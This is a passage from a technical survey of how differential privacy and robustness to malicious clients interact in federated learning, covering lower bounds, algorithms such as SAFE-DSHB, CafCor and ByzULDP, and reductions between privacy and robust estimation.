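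*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, proves that no rule can pass the test once clients add any noise, whatever the batch size. As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so the ratio of noise to gradient grows without limit. Ordinary sampling error has the same effect whenever clients' gradients still vary at the minimum. Much ordinary training therefore also fails the test, which makes it a poor guide to what is impossible.

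The follow-up therefore relaxes the test and applies it only where the true gradient is longer than a threshold $\eta$. Training then provably reaches a point where the gradient is about as short as $\eta$, but it may get no further. The threshold still depends on the model's size, because $\eta^2$ must be at least of the order of $d\ln(1/\delta)$ divided by the product of $\epsilon$, the batch size and the dataset size.

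This version also shows that the two guarantees interact. Larger batches reduce the guaranteed final error when clients add noise and some clients are malicious, but batch size has no effect on it when only one of these is present. In experiments with small image classifiers, training often reached reasonable accuracy even when the relaxed test failed. In a note since added to the front page, the group calls its model of resilience restrictive and refers readers to the 2023 analysis by Allouah and colleagues.

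### The three-way trade-off

Allouah and colleagues dropped the test and asked how small an error any algorithm can guarantee. In their setting, the server is honest-but-curious and the privacy guarantee protects single records. The error is the expected gap between the final model's loss on the honest clients' data and the lowest loss any model could reach on that data. They give a lower bound on this error of the order of

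$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2 n m^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\epsilon^2 m^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{n}\,G^2,$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. As before, the model has $d$ parameters, up to $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and each client holds $m$ records. The privacy parameter $\epsilon$ now applies to the whole of training instead of a single round. The new symbol, $G$, limits how much honest clients' data differ: at any model, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is at most $G^2$.

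The term with $d$ is the error from requiring privacy alone, and the term with $G^2$ is the error from requiring robustness alone. The middle term is the additional error from requiring both. It is zero when there are no malicious clients, and it shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ grows and the privacy guarantee weakens.

The joint term and the robustness term have the same form, and together they equal

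$$\frac{f}{n}\left(G^2+\frac{1}{\epsilon^2m^2}\right).$$

Malicious clients can already exploit real differences between honest clients, because the server cannot tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one. This suggests that privacy noise helps attackers by making honest clients look more different from each other than they are.

If 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, each hold 1,000 records and the model has a million parameters, the terms are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

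| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Privacy | $0.01/\epsilon^2$ |
| Joint | $0.0000001/\epsilon^2$ |
| Joint, for a rule that adds a factor $d$ | $0.1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Robustness | $0.1\,G^2$ |

The joint term is only a hundred-thousandth of the privacy term. In general it is $f/d$ times the privacy term, and models nearly always have far more parameters ($d$) than attackers ($f$). On this account, combining privacy against the server with robustness itself adds almost nothing to the error that privacy already causes.

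That holds only with the right robust rule. If the rule's guarantee has an extra factor $d$ in the joint term, that term becomes $f$ times the privacy term, or ten times in this example. The two terms then add up to $0.11/\epsilon^2$ instead of $0.01/\epsilon^2$. To compensate, each client would need either an $\epsilon$ about 3.3 times as large or about 3.3 times as many records.

### How the proof works

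The proof uses a simple learning task in which the model is a vector and the best model is the average of the honest clients' records. It treats the three terms separately.

The privacy term comes from the case where every client holds the same dataset. The distributed algorithm is then an ordinary algorithm that queries one dataset $n$ times, and its total privacy loss is roughly $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. Earlier work on private averages showed that an algorithm with privacy loss $\epsilon'$ has squared error of at least order $d/(\epsilon'^2m^2)$. Substituting $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ for $\epsilon'$ gives the privacy term.

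For the robustness term, suppose $n-f$ clients hold only copies of a record $x$ and the other $f$ hold only copies of $-x$. If the $f$ clients are malicious, the right answer is $x$. If they are instead honest clients with unusual data, and $f$ of the clients that hold $x$ are malicious, the right answer is closer to zero. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in at least one of them.

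The joint term comes from combining these ideas. Suppose one client holds real data with an average between $-1$ and 1, $f$ clients hold only $-1$, and the rest hold only 1. Because any $n-f$ clients could be the honest ones, an upper bound on the algorithm's error also bounds how far its output can be from the real client's average, but more loosely, by a factor of about $n/f$. Under privacy, the squared error on that average must be at least of order $1/(\epsilon^2m^2)$. Dividing this by $n/f$ gives the joint term.

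### Where the lower bound applies

The theorem requires a very small $\epsilon$, namely

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}}.$$

With 100 clients and 1,000 records each, the limit on $\epsilon$ is about 0.0067, and at that value the privacy term is about 220. The records in that part of the proof have length 1, so an algorithm that always output zero would have an error of at most 1. In this example, the lower bound therefore applies only at values of $\epsilon$ where the formula already rules out useful learning. For the privacy term to fall below 1 while $\epsilon$ stays within the limit, each client would need about 18,000 records.

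Another condition is more awkward. The theorem covers only algorithms with an error of at most

$$\frac{f+1}{100(n-f)},$$

which is about 0.0012 in the example, and it assumes that $G$ is at least 1. But the argument for the robustness term, with its constants left in, gives every algorithm an error of at least 0.0078 for these values of $n$ and $f$ when $G = 1$. No algorithm can meet both requirements, and the same conflict arises whenever $f$ is at least 1. Allouah and colleagues say that an older proof technique would remove the restrictions on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the error, at the cost of a somewhat looser bound. Without that version written out, the joint term stands on firmer ground as a description of what one algorithm achieves than as a limit on all of them.

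### An algorithm that reaches the bound

The algorithm is called SAFE-DSHB. In each round, an honest client does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of its records, clips each record's gradient and averages the results.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the average.
3. It mixes the noisy gradient into a running average of its earlier ones, known as momentum, and sends that to the server.

The server combines the clients' running averages with a robust rule and updates the model. The clients must spread one privacy budget over all $T$ rounds, so the noise in each round has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The running average partly cancels this noise because the noise is independent from round to round. Averaging does not weaken privacy, because each client computes the average from gradients that are already noisy.

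For smooth, strongly convex problems with gradients of limited size, Allouah and colleagues prove that the error of SAFE-DSHB has the same three terms, up to a logarithmic factor. This result requires only that $\epsilon$ be at most $\ln(1/\delta)$, or about 11.5 when $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The formula therefore describes achievable error for the values of $\epsilon$ that people use in practice.

The result depends on a new robust rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every possible group of $n-f$ updates, SMEA computes the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the updates along the direction in which they vary most. It then averages the updates in the group whose largest eigenvalue is smallest.

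Standard guarantees for rules such as the median instead use the total variance, summed over all $d$ entries. Privacy noise adds the same variance to each entry, so the total can be up to $d$ times the variance in any one direction. This causes the extra factor $d$ in the table.

This loss actually occurs with the median. In the earlier model with a million parameters and noise of 0.01 per entry, suppose every entry of the true gradient is 0.001, so the gradient has length 1. If 10 of the 100 clients send hugely negative values everywhere, the median in each entry moves down to roughly the 44th percentile of the honest values. The shift is only 0.0014, but it changes the median's average value from 0.001 to $-0.0004$, so the model moves the wrong way in every entry on average. SMEA would exclude these attackers because ten clients pushing in the same direction produce a huge variance along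 it.

SMEA's weakness is its running time, which grows exponentially with the number of malicious clients. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, it must compare about 17 trillion groups in every round. Allouah and colleagues report that the worst-case running time scales with the number of groups times $d^3$. They tested the rule only in small experiments and left a faster version to future work.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) gives an aggregation rule called CAF that needs to know only an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. It runs in time on the order of $f(nd^2+d^3)$, which removes the exponential growth, although $d^3$ is still $10^{18}$ for a million parameters. An implementation can avoid building the full covariance matrix by computing its products with vectors indirectly.

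### When malicious clients skip the noise

In the opening example, the attacker gained an advantage by sending a vector without noise. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) studies this advantage for data collection in general, using protocols in which each user holds one record and sends one message.

The classic case is randomised response, a way to survey people about a sensitive yes-or-no question. Each user reports the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite answer with probability 45%, which gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.2. Suppose a million users take part and the true answer is yes for half of the honest ones. The server can estimate this share from the reports, but the randomness shrinks any departure from 50% to a tenth of its true size, so the server has to multiply the observed departure by ten.

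Now suppose 10,000 users, 1% of the total, are malicious. If they lie about their answers but randomise as instructed, the estimate rises from 50% to 50.5%. If they skip the randomisation and always report yes, it rises to 55%, because the server's correction multiplies the effect of every report by ten, including theirs.

Cheu and colleagues prove that every protocol of this one-message kind has the same weakness. Privacy makes each message almost independent of the user's data, so even large changes in the data change the messages only slightly. To learn anything, the server must react strongly to small changes in the messages, and malicious users can easily produce such changes. If $f$ of the $n$ users are malicious, they can shift an estimated average by the order of $f/(\epsilon n)$, whereas lying about their data would shift it by only $f/n$.

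Attackers can do more damage when the server estimates how often people use each of $d$ words than when it averages gradients. They can distort the estimated word frequencies by about $f\sqrt{d}/(\epsilon n)$, so with 10,000 words and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a malicious share on the order of 0.5% is enough to make the result useless. For averages of gradients, a well-designed protocol can limit the attackers' influence to about $f/(\epsilon n)$, without the factor $\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Allouah and colleagues likewise found that the number of parameters need not multiply the joint term.

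The damage attackers can do depends on the protocol as much as on the task. Cheu and colleagues found that protocols with equal accuracy among honest users can differ greatly in how far attackers can skew their results. They recommend either forcing users to randomise correctly, for example with software that proves which code it runs, or using cryptography to imitate central DP. The first option has some theoretical support. Allouah and colleagues cite a result that local DP and robustness no longer interfere with each other if attackers can change only their data and must then add the noise honestly.

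The results of Cheu and colleagues do not carry over directly from surveys to training, because in training the server queries each client many times and each client holds many records. But in both settings, the more noise the honest clients add, the more a malicious client can distort the result by sending a message without noise.

### Dropping the limit on gradients

The upper bound for SAFE-DSHB assumes that gradients never exceed some fixed length. This assumption fails even for a function as simple as $x^2$, whose gradient grows without limit as $x$ moves away from zero. Clipping enforces a limit but distorts the gradients, and most analyses ignore the distortion.

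*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption with an algorithm called Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients, as in SAFE-DSHB, and a stored estimate of that average. It clips the difference between the two, adds noise and sends the result. The server keeps its own running estimate for each client, adds a small fraction of every message to it, and applies a robust rule to the estimates. Because the client clips only the difference, whatever is cut off in one round remains in the difference and is sent in later rounds.

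Islamov and colleagues prove convergence for smooth problems that need not be convex, provided the random errors in clients' gradients rarely take extreme values. The guarantee holds with high probability, while Allouah and colleagues bound only the average outcome. With a robust rule of quality $c$, the average squared length of the gradient over training is of the order of $R + R^{2/3}$, up to a factor that depends on the problem, where

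$$R = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon\sqrt{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{cf}{n}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{cf}{n}}.$$

The three parts are again a privacy part, a joint part, and a robustness part. The joint part contains $\sqrt{d}$, whereas the joint part of the lower bound by Allouah and colleagues does not depend on $d$. Islamov and colleagues nevertheless describe their analysis as essentially tight because it has the same form as that lower bound. In the example with 100 clients and 10 attackers, with $c = 1$, the joint part is three times the privacy part. The new algorithm thus drops an unrealistic assumption but brings back the dependence on model size that SMEA had removed. It works with any standard robust rule, and the guarantees for those rules use the total variance.

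The bound also does not improve as clients collect more records. The client clips its whole message instead of each record's gradient, so the noise does not shrink with the size of the batch. Islamov and colleagues leave the gains from random sampling to future work. They tested the algorithm on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and $\epsilon$ between 3 and 23, although their privacy theorem covers only $\epsilon$ below 1. The algorithm matched or beat SAFE-DSHB's test accuracy under two attacks.

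### How far worst-case bounds reach

A lower bound of this kind means that for every algorithm, some dataset and some attack cause at least the stated error. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, but a particular training run may still do much better. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses datasets built to be as confusing as possible, in which whole groups of clients hold nothing but 1 or $-1$. An attacker would also have to know a lot about the honest clients to exploit these datasets fully.

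Experiments, by contrast, can make a defence look stronger than it is. In their follow-up, Guerraoui and colleagues suggest that training survived violations of the relaxed test partly because the best known attacks are weaker than the worst case. A defence that withstands today's attacks may fail against a better one, and only a proof can rule that out. The upper bound for SAFE-DSHB is proven for anything $f$ clients might send, but only on problems that meet its assumptions. There is no matching lower bound for deep networks, whose loss functions are not strongly convex.

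Other combinations of assumptions also remain open. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still describes the interaction between local DP and robustness as largely underexplored. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) finds the best possible rate when the privacy guarantee protects whole clients and the server is trusted, but lists the rate for an untrusted server as an open question.

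The theorem of Allouah and colleagues also assumes that clients never communicate with each other, so each must add enough noise to protect itself without help. The lower bound does not cover schemes in which clients share secrets, which let them add noise that hides each update from the server but largely cancels when the server combines the updates.

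## Conditions under which privacy and robustness compete less

Under local DP, clients add noise before the server filters their updates, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. A server that clients trust can filter the updates before any noise is added, limit the influence of suspicious ones, and then add noise once, to the combined result. Privacy can then even help integrity, because limiting how much the model depends on any one client also limits how much a malicious client can change it.

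### Group privacy

Suppose training satisfies client-level DP with $\delta=0$, so that replacing one client's contribution changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. To replace $k$ contributions, swap them one at a time. This produces a chain of datasets $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_k$ in which neighbours differ in one client, and the factors multiply:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d_k)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d_{k-1})\in S]\le\dots\le e^{k\epsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d_0)\in S].$$

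Group privacy limits the effect of changing several inputs to a differentially private algorithm. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, changing $k=5$ inputs multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. If $\delta$ is not zero, each change adds another $\delta$ to this bound and later changes magnify it, for a total of about $6.2\,\delta$ in this example.

If $S$ is the set of bad models, the inequality becomes an integrity guarantee. Suppose training on honest data produces a bad model once in 1,000 runs. Five malicious clients can raise that rate to at most 1.65 in 1,000, whatever they send, and fifty can raise it to at most about 15%. For a hundred, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only against a number of malicious clients on the order of $1/\epsilon$, however many clients take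 part.

The guarantee holds for malicious clients only because the server clips every update it receives and adds the noise itself. Local DP gives no such guarantee, because a malicious client can skip adding its noise, as in the attacks that Cheu and colleagues studied.

### From privacy to robustness

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turned this argument into a general theorem about estimating something from $n$ records. Suppose a private method fails with probability at most $\beta$ on clean data. If an attacker then alters a share $\tau$ of the records, the method fails with probability at most

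$$e^{\epsilon\tau n}(\beta+\tau n\,\delta).$$

The method is robust as long as $\beta$ and $\delta$ are small enough to offset the exponential factor. For a fixed share of corrupted records, both must shrink exponentially as the number of records $n$ grows. With 1,000 records, 100 of them corrupted, and $\epsilon=1$, the factor is $e^{100}$. To keep the failure probability below 1%, $\beta$ would have to be under about $4\times10^{-46}$ and $\delta$ even smaller, whereas a typical $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$.

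Programmers usually lower an algorithm's failure probability by running it several times, but each extra run of a private algorithm uses more of the privacy budget. Georgiev and Hopkins show that, for many estimation problems, the statistically best private methods reach tiny failure probabilities by other means, which makes them robust without further work. Fast methods often don't reach such low probabilities, and deep networks usually have no proven failure probability from which to infer robustness.

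The theorem also implies that limits on robust algorithms can apply to private ones. Consider estimating an average with $d$ entries, of which only $k$ are non-zero. Without privacy or robustness, about $k\log d$ records are enough. A fast robust algorithm needs about $k^2$ if a variant of the planted clique conjecture (a common assumption about hard graph problems) is true. A fast private algorithm with a small enough failure probability is automatically robust, so it also needs about $k^2$. With $k=100$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$, that is 10,000 records instead of roughly 1,400, ignoring constants.

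### From robustness to privacy

Getting privacy from robustness takes more work than the reverse, because a robust rule is not private by itself. Krum, for example, resists malicious clients by choosing one client's update, which it then publishes exactly. Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, give two reasons why robustness does not guarantee privacy. Privacy must hold for every possible dataset, while robustness proofs assume that the honest data follows some reasonable distribution. Privacy also requires the output to be insensitive to changes in ordinary records, while a robust rule only has to resist outliers.

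Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, close the gap with a method that works for any robust estimator. For each possible output, the method computes $k$, the number of records that would have to change for the estimator to return that output. It then picks an output at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\epsilon k/2}$.

Suppose the records are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the estimator is the median, and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 10.

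| Output | Records to change | Weight with $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 or 4 | 1 | 0.61 each |
| 1 or 5 | 2 | 0.37 each |
| 0, or 6 to 10 | 3 | 0.22 each |

If one person's record changes, each count changes by at most one, so each weight changes by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon/2}$. The sum of the weights changes by at most the same factor, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, as DP requires.

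With only five records, the method is inaccurate and returns 3 only 23% of the time. With 1,000 copies of each number, moving the median to 2 or 4 takes about 500 changes, and the method practically always returns 3. If records can be arbitrarily large, the method would be useless for the average at any sample size, because changing one record can produce any average. The private answer is therefore accurate only if the underlying estimator is robust.

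The method can still go wrong when there are too many possible outputs, since many unlikely answers can together outweigh the good ones. Asi and colleagues prove that the private method is about as accurate as the robust one under corruption of a share

$$\tau\gtrsim\frac{d\ln R+\ln(1/\beta)}{n\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $R$ is the size of the range they lie in. When there is only one parameter, this share is about $1/(n\epsilon)$ up to logarithms. In that case they prove an equivalence: the smallest error a private method can guarantee is of the same order as the smallest error a robust method can guarantee at that level of corruption.

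With $d$ parameters, the equivalence loosens by a factor of $d$. For a model with a million parameters and $\epsilon=1$, the formula requires a robust rule that tolerates at least a million corrupted records, even ignoring logarithmic factors. Since no rule tolerates the corruption of half its data, the dataset must contain more than two million records. The method also gives no efficient way to count how many records would have to change to produce each output.

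Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently found the same reduction and made it efficient in some cases. The efficient version requires that the robust estimator come from the sum-of-squares method, which turns certain kinds of proof into polynomial-time algorithms, and that the possible parameters form a convex set. If $\delta$ is zero, that set must also be bounded. If $\delta$ is non-zero, the set can be unbounded as long as the estimator satisfies a stronger, worst-case form of robustness.

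One of their algorithms estimates the average of bell-shaped data with $d$ entries. To reach error $a$, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{d}{a^2}+\frac{d}{a\epsilon}+\frac{d\ln R}{\epsilon}$$

records, leaving aside logarithmic factors and the failure probability. With $d=1{,}000$, $a=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the first term, which is the cost of accuracy alone, is 100,000, while the second is only 10,000. If an attacker corrupts a share $\tau$ of the records, the error rises from $a$ to roughly $a+\tau$. The errors from privacy and corruption simply add up, with no joint term.

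Requiring an algorithm to run fast can still increase its error. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, use the reduction to estimate an average when prior information about it is available. In the simplest case, privacy adds an error of about $d/(\epsilon n)$ if running time does not matter. Their fast algorithm adds another error of about $d^{3/4}/(\epsilon^{1/2}n^{3/4})$. With $d=10{,}000$ entries, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ records and $\epsilon=1$, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.032. They also prove that no algorithm in a broad class, used as a stand-in for all fast algorithms, can avoid the larger error when the failure probability must be exponentially small.

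### Certified robustness in federated learning

These reductions concern a single estimate from a central dataset. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies group privacy to a model trained over many rounds. It uses central DP at the client level, with a trusted server.

Their main guarantee concerns the model's prediction for a given input. Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its top class over all random outcomes of training, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. If $\delta$ is zero, $k$ malicious clients can divide $F_A$ by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by at most the same factor. The top class therefore stays on top as long as

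$$k<\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

With confidences of 90% and 10% and $\epsilon=0.5$, the prediction is safe from two malicious clients. If $\epsilon$ falls to 0.1 and the confidences stay the same, it is safe from ten. But stronger privacy needs more noise, and if that noise reduces the confidences to 55% and 45%, the prediction is safe from only one. Stronger privacy therefore increases robustness up to a point, beyond which the added noise reduces it.

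The experiments followed this pattern. When 200 clients trained a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the certificate covered the most attackers, about four, at $\epsilon\approx0.63$, with 97% accuracy on clean data. The best $\epsilon$ was lower for two harder tasks, at about 0.15 for telling photographs of planes from photographs of birds and 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. The certificate covered fewer attackers when clients' data differed more.

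Four clients out of 200 is a small share compared with what a median tolerates, but the certificate holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. However, the certificate is hard to use together with the privacy guarantee it comes from. Xie and colleagues estimated the average confidences by training 1,000 models. Predicting with all of them would multiply the privacy loss by 1,000 under the basic rule for adding up losses, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.63 to 630. Using a single model preserves privacy but gives little confidence in the certificate.

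A second guarantee limits how well an attack can do on average. Suppose the attacker wants a low loss on images that carry a backdoor trigger and the attacker's chosen label. With $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring $\delta$, five malicious clients cannot push this loss below 61% of its value under honest training. For a given loss under honest training, stronger privacy always raises this bound.

Xie and colleagues prove the same results for record-level privacy, where $k$ is the number of poisoned records instead of malicious clients. Here clients add the noise themselves, so the proof assumes that even attackers run the training program correctly and can falsify only their data.

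### The price with a trusted server

Clipping and noise limit malicious clients but do not try to filter them out. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* considers a trusted server that also applies a robust rule. The privacy guarantee protects whole clients, and the adversaries are other clients and outsiders who see the published models. For any such algorithm, the squared length of the gradient at the final model can be at least of the order of

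$$\frac{f}{n}G^2+\left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(n-f)^2},$$

where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and $G$ again measures how much honest clients' data differ. The second term is the error from privacy, and malicious clients multiply it by $1+f/n$. Since $f$ is less than half of $n$, the multiplier stays below 1.5. The formula leaves out constant factors anyway, so a multiplier of this size does not change the order of the error.

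This comparison uses the $n-f$ honest clients training on their own as its baseline. If a quarter of the clients are malicious, the privacy term is about 2.2 times what it would be if all $n$ were honest, mostly because fewer honest clients share the noise. The number of records per client does not appear in the formula because, in the worst case, a client's records are all copies of one another and collecting more does not help.

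Filtering first and adding noise afterwards can still fail, because the server must scale the noise to the largest change one client can make to the filtered result. For an average of $n$ updates clipped to length $C$, this maximum change is $2C/n$. For a median, it may not shrink with $n$ at all. If 500 clients send 0 and 500 send 1, one more client decides whether the median is 0 or 1, but moves the average by only about a thousandth. The trimmed mean is much less sensitive than the median because it averages $n-2f$ values per coordinate, so one client can move each coordinate by at most $2C/(n-2f)$.

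Longer training increases the noise because the server must spread one privacy budget over $T$ rounds. In the paper's convergence analysis for non-convex problems, the error from noise is proportional to $T/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. With the common choice of $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, this error grows as $T^{3/2}$, so longer training weakens the guarantee.

The proposed algorithm, ByzULDP, fixes this with momentum on the server. Before filtering, the server replaces each client's message with a weighted average of the new message, with a small weight $\rho$, and the previous round's noisy result, with weight $1-\rho$. The previous result is already private, so reusing it causes no further privacy loss. One client can now move the outcome only $\rho$ times as far, so the server can shrink the noise by the same factor. The error from noise becomes proportional to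 $\rho^2T/\gamma$. If $\rho$ is proportional to $\gamma$, the error is proportional to $\gamma T$, which stays bounded when $\gamma$ shrinks as $1/T$. Because the trimmed mean shifts and scales along with its inputs, the mixing has the same effect as a running average of the noisy results over many rounds.

For strongly convex problems, ByzULDP with the trimmed mean matches the lower bound up to a factor that depends on the problem's curvature, provided a fixed fraction of participants is malicious. No such match exists for non-convex problems. The trimmed mean is good enough here because it operates on the updates before noise is added. Under local DP, its guarantee would be worse by a factor of $d$.

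Experiments also suggest that removing the server's momentum harms training, though an error bound that grows with $T$ does not prove that training fails without it. The experiments used 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, and two datasets of small images, with only two of the ten classes per client. When the server added privacy noise, switching off its momentum cut accuracy by more than 30% in the worst cases. Even without privacy noise, momentum raised the trimmed mean's accuracy on handwritten digits from 67.5% to 87.1% under an attack that reverses the updates. Under a subtler attack, however, momentum lowered the median's accuracy from 38.9% to 21.6%.

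### Noise that cancels

Without a trusted server, clients have to add noise themselves, which normally leads to the much larger error of local DP. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* avoids most of that error by assuming that every pair of clients shares a secret random seed, which is a weaker assumption than a trusted server. Its algorithm, CafCor, assumes an honest-but-curious server that may collude with the malicious clients.

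Clients set up the seeds once, before training, and use them to generate pairwise Gaussian noise. This noise cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation, but it is small enough that a robust rule can still get some information from each message. Each client also adds a little independent noise to its clipped gradient, because the sum would otherwise be exact and could leak information. It then sends a running average of its noisy gradients.

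Suppose local DP requires each of 100 honest clients to add noise of variance 1. In CafCor, ignoring constants, each client can instead add 99 pairwise terms of variance 0.01 each and its own noise of variance 0.01, so each message still carries noise of total variance 1. The pairwise terms cancel in the average, leaving only the clients' own noise. Its standard deviation is 0.01, compared with 0.1 under local DP and about 0.01 with a trusted server.

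Malicious clients can prevent some of this cancellation because they need not subtract the noise they share. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, ten pairwise terms in every honest message remain uncancelled, and the noise in the average of the honest messages has a standard deviation of about 0.035. Malicious clients can also give their seeds to the server, which can use them to remove those terms from honest messages. The remaining noise is large enough to protect honest clients even if all malicious clients do this. If at least one malicious client keeps its seeds secret, honest clients can leave out the noise they each add on their own, because the noise they share with that malicious client serves the same purpose.

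The server filters the messages with the CAF rule, which gives every update a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps:

1. It computes the weighted average and finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. It lowers each update's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the average along that direction. The furthest update loses all its weight.
3. It stops once the weights add up to less than $n-2f$.

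The rule returns the average from the round with the smallest maximum variance. For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 100, the initial average is 20.92. The first pass removes the 100 and leaves the other weights at about 0.94, which gives an average of 1.15. The next pass brings the total weight below 3, so the rule stops and returns 1.15, which is the average of the four honest values.

For strongly convex problems with client-level privacy, the main error terms compare as follows, leaving aside logarithmic factors.

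| Who adds the noise | Error | With $n=100$ and $f=10$, relative to a trusted server |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | $d/(n^2\epsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Clients with shared seeds (CafCor) | $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\epsilon^2)$ | 11 |
| Clients on their own (local DP) | $d/(n\epsilon^2)$ | 100 |

CafCor comes close to a trusted server only when there are few malicious clients. If 10% of clients are always malicious, its error is never much less than a tenth of the error under local DP, however many clients join. Replacing CAF with the trimmed mean would raise the bound to $fd/(n\epsilon^2)$, which is no better than local DP. A client that loses its connection leaves its partners' noise uncancelled, just as a malicious one does.

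The main experiment trained a 431,080-parameter network on small images, using 100 clients with similar data. The malicious clients hid small, coordinated shifts within the normal spread of updates. With five malicious clients and no collusion with the server, accuracy was 83% on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, matching a trusted server with no attack. Collusion lowered the accuracy on digits by 8%. Local DP with ordinary averaging rarely exceeded 30%.

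These results are for $\epsilon$ between 26.4 and 39.6. Even the lower value allows one client's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 300 billion, so the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. The ranking of the methods is more informative than their accuracy. In the ByzULDP experiments, CafCor did worse than the trimmed mean with server momentum, but the trimmed mean benefited from a trusted server.

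A separate test compared robust aggregation rules in a setting with ten honest clients, record-level privacy and as much noise as a trusted server would add. When three to five attackers flipped labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, nearly the same as with no attack. The best of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached just over 50%. MultiKrum matched CAF on clothing images under this attack but did much worse when attackers reversed their updates.

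### When more noise helps on new data

The bounds so far concern how well a model fits the clients' training data. Users care about the model's loss on new data, which is the training loss plus a gap called the generalisation error. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* shows that the conflict between local DP and robustness does not always extend to this gap.

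The paper analyses a version of SAFE-DSHB without momentum, with an honest-but-curious server and record-level privacy. It measures stability, or how much the final model's loss can change when one honest record changes. A stable algorithm cannot fit the peculiarities of its training records too closely, so stability limits the generalisation error.

Under weak privacy, noise makes the algorithm less stable if some clients are malicious. The attackers can behave differently depending on whether a particular record is present, and so turn a small change in the data into a large change in the model. Noise gives the attackers more room to do this without being filtered out. For strongly convex problems, stability is at worst of the order of

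$$\frac{C^2}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{(n-f)m}+\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{c}\,\frac{\sigma}{C}\sqrt{1+\frac{d}{n-f}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ measures the loss function's curvature, $\sigma$ is the noise per coordinate, $c$ is the quality of the robust rule and $m$ is the number of records per client. The last term grows with the noise. It disappears when there are no malicious clients, because $c$ is then zero. The paper also constructs a convex problem on which the harmful effect of noise actually occurs.

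To exploit a record, the attackers must first detect it, which is membership inference. Once the noise is strong enough to make detection unreliable, they can no longer adapt their behaviour to the record. DP then has its ordinary effect of limiting the change in loss, to at most $e^\epsilon-1+\delta$ times the largest possible loss. This limit is about 10.5% of the largest possible loss for $\epsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, and it falls towards zero as privacy strengthens. So the generalisation error first rises with the noise and then falls. It peaks where $\epsilon$ is of the order of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is about 3.4 for $\delta=10^{-5}$, but the constant depends on the problem. The paper's experiments support this pattern and suggest that the worst case is relevant in realistic settings.

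A model can have a small generalisation error and still perform badly. An algorithm that ignores its data has no generalisation error, because it performs equally badly on training records and new ones. Strong noise can reduce the generalisation error, but it increases the training loss, so their sum, the loss on new records, can still rise. The analysis also assumes that attackers can read every message between honest clients and the server. If the connections were encrypted, attackers would see only the published models, unless the server colluded with them, and a record in the training data would be harder to detect.

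### What each result asks clients to trust

| Result | Role of the server | What malicious clients can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions between privacy and robustness | Trusted with every record | Alter a limited share of the records |
| Certified prediction, client level | Trusted to clip and add noise | Send anything |
| ByzULDP | Trusted to filter and add noise | Send anything and see the published models |
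| CafCor | Honest-but-curious | Send anything and give the server their seeds |
| Generalisation result | Honest-but-curious | Send anything and read all messages |

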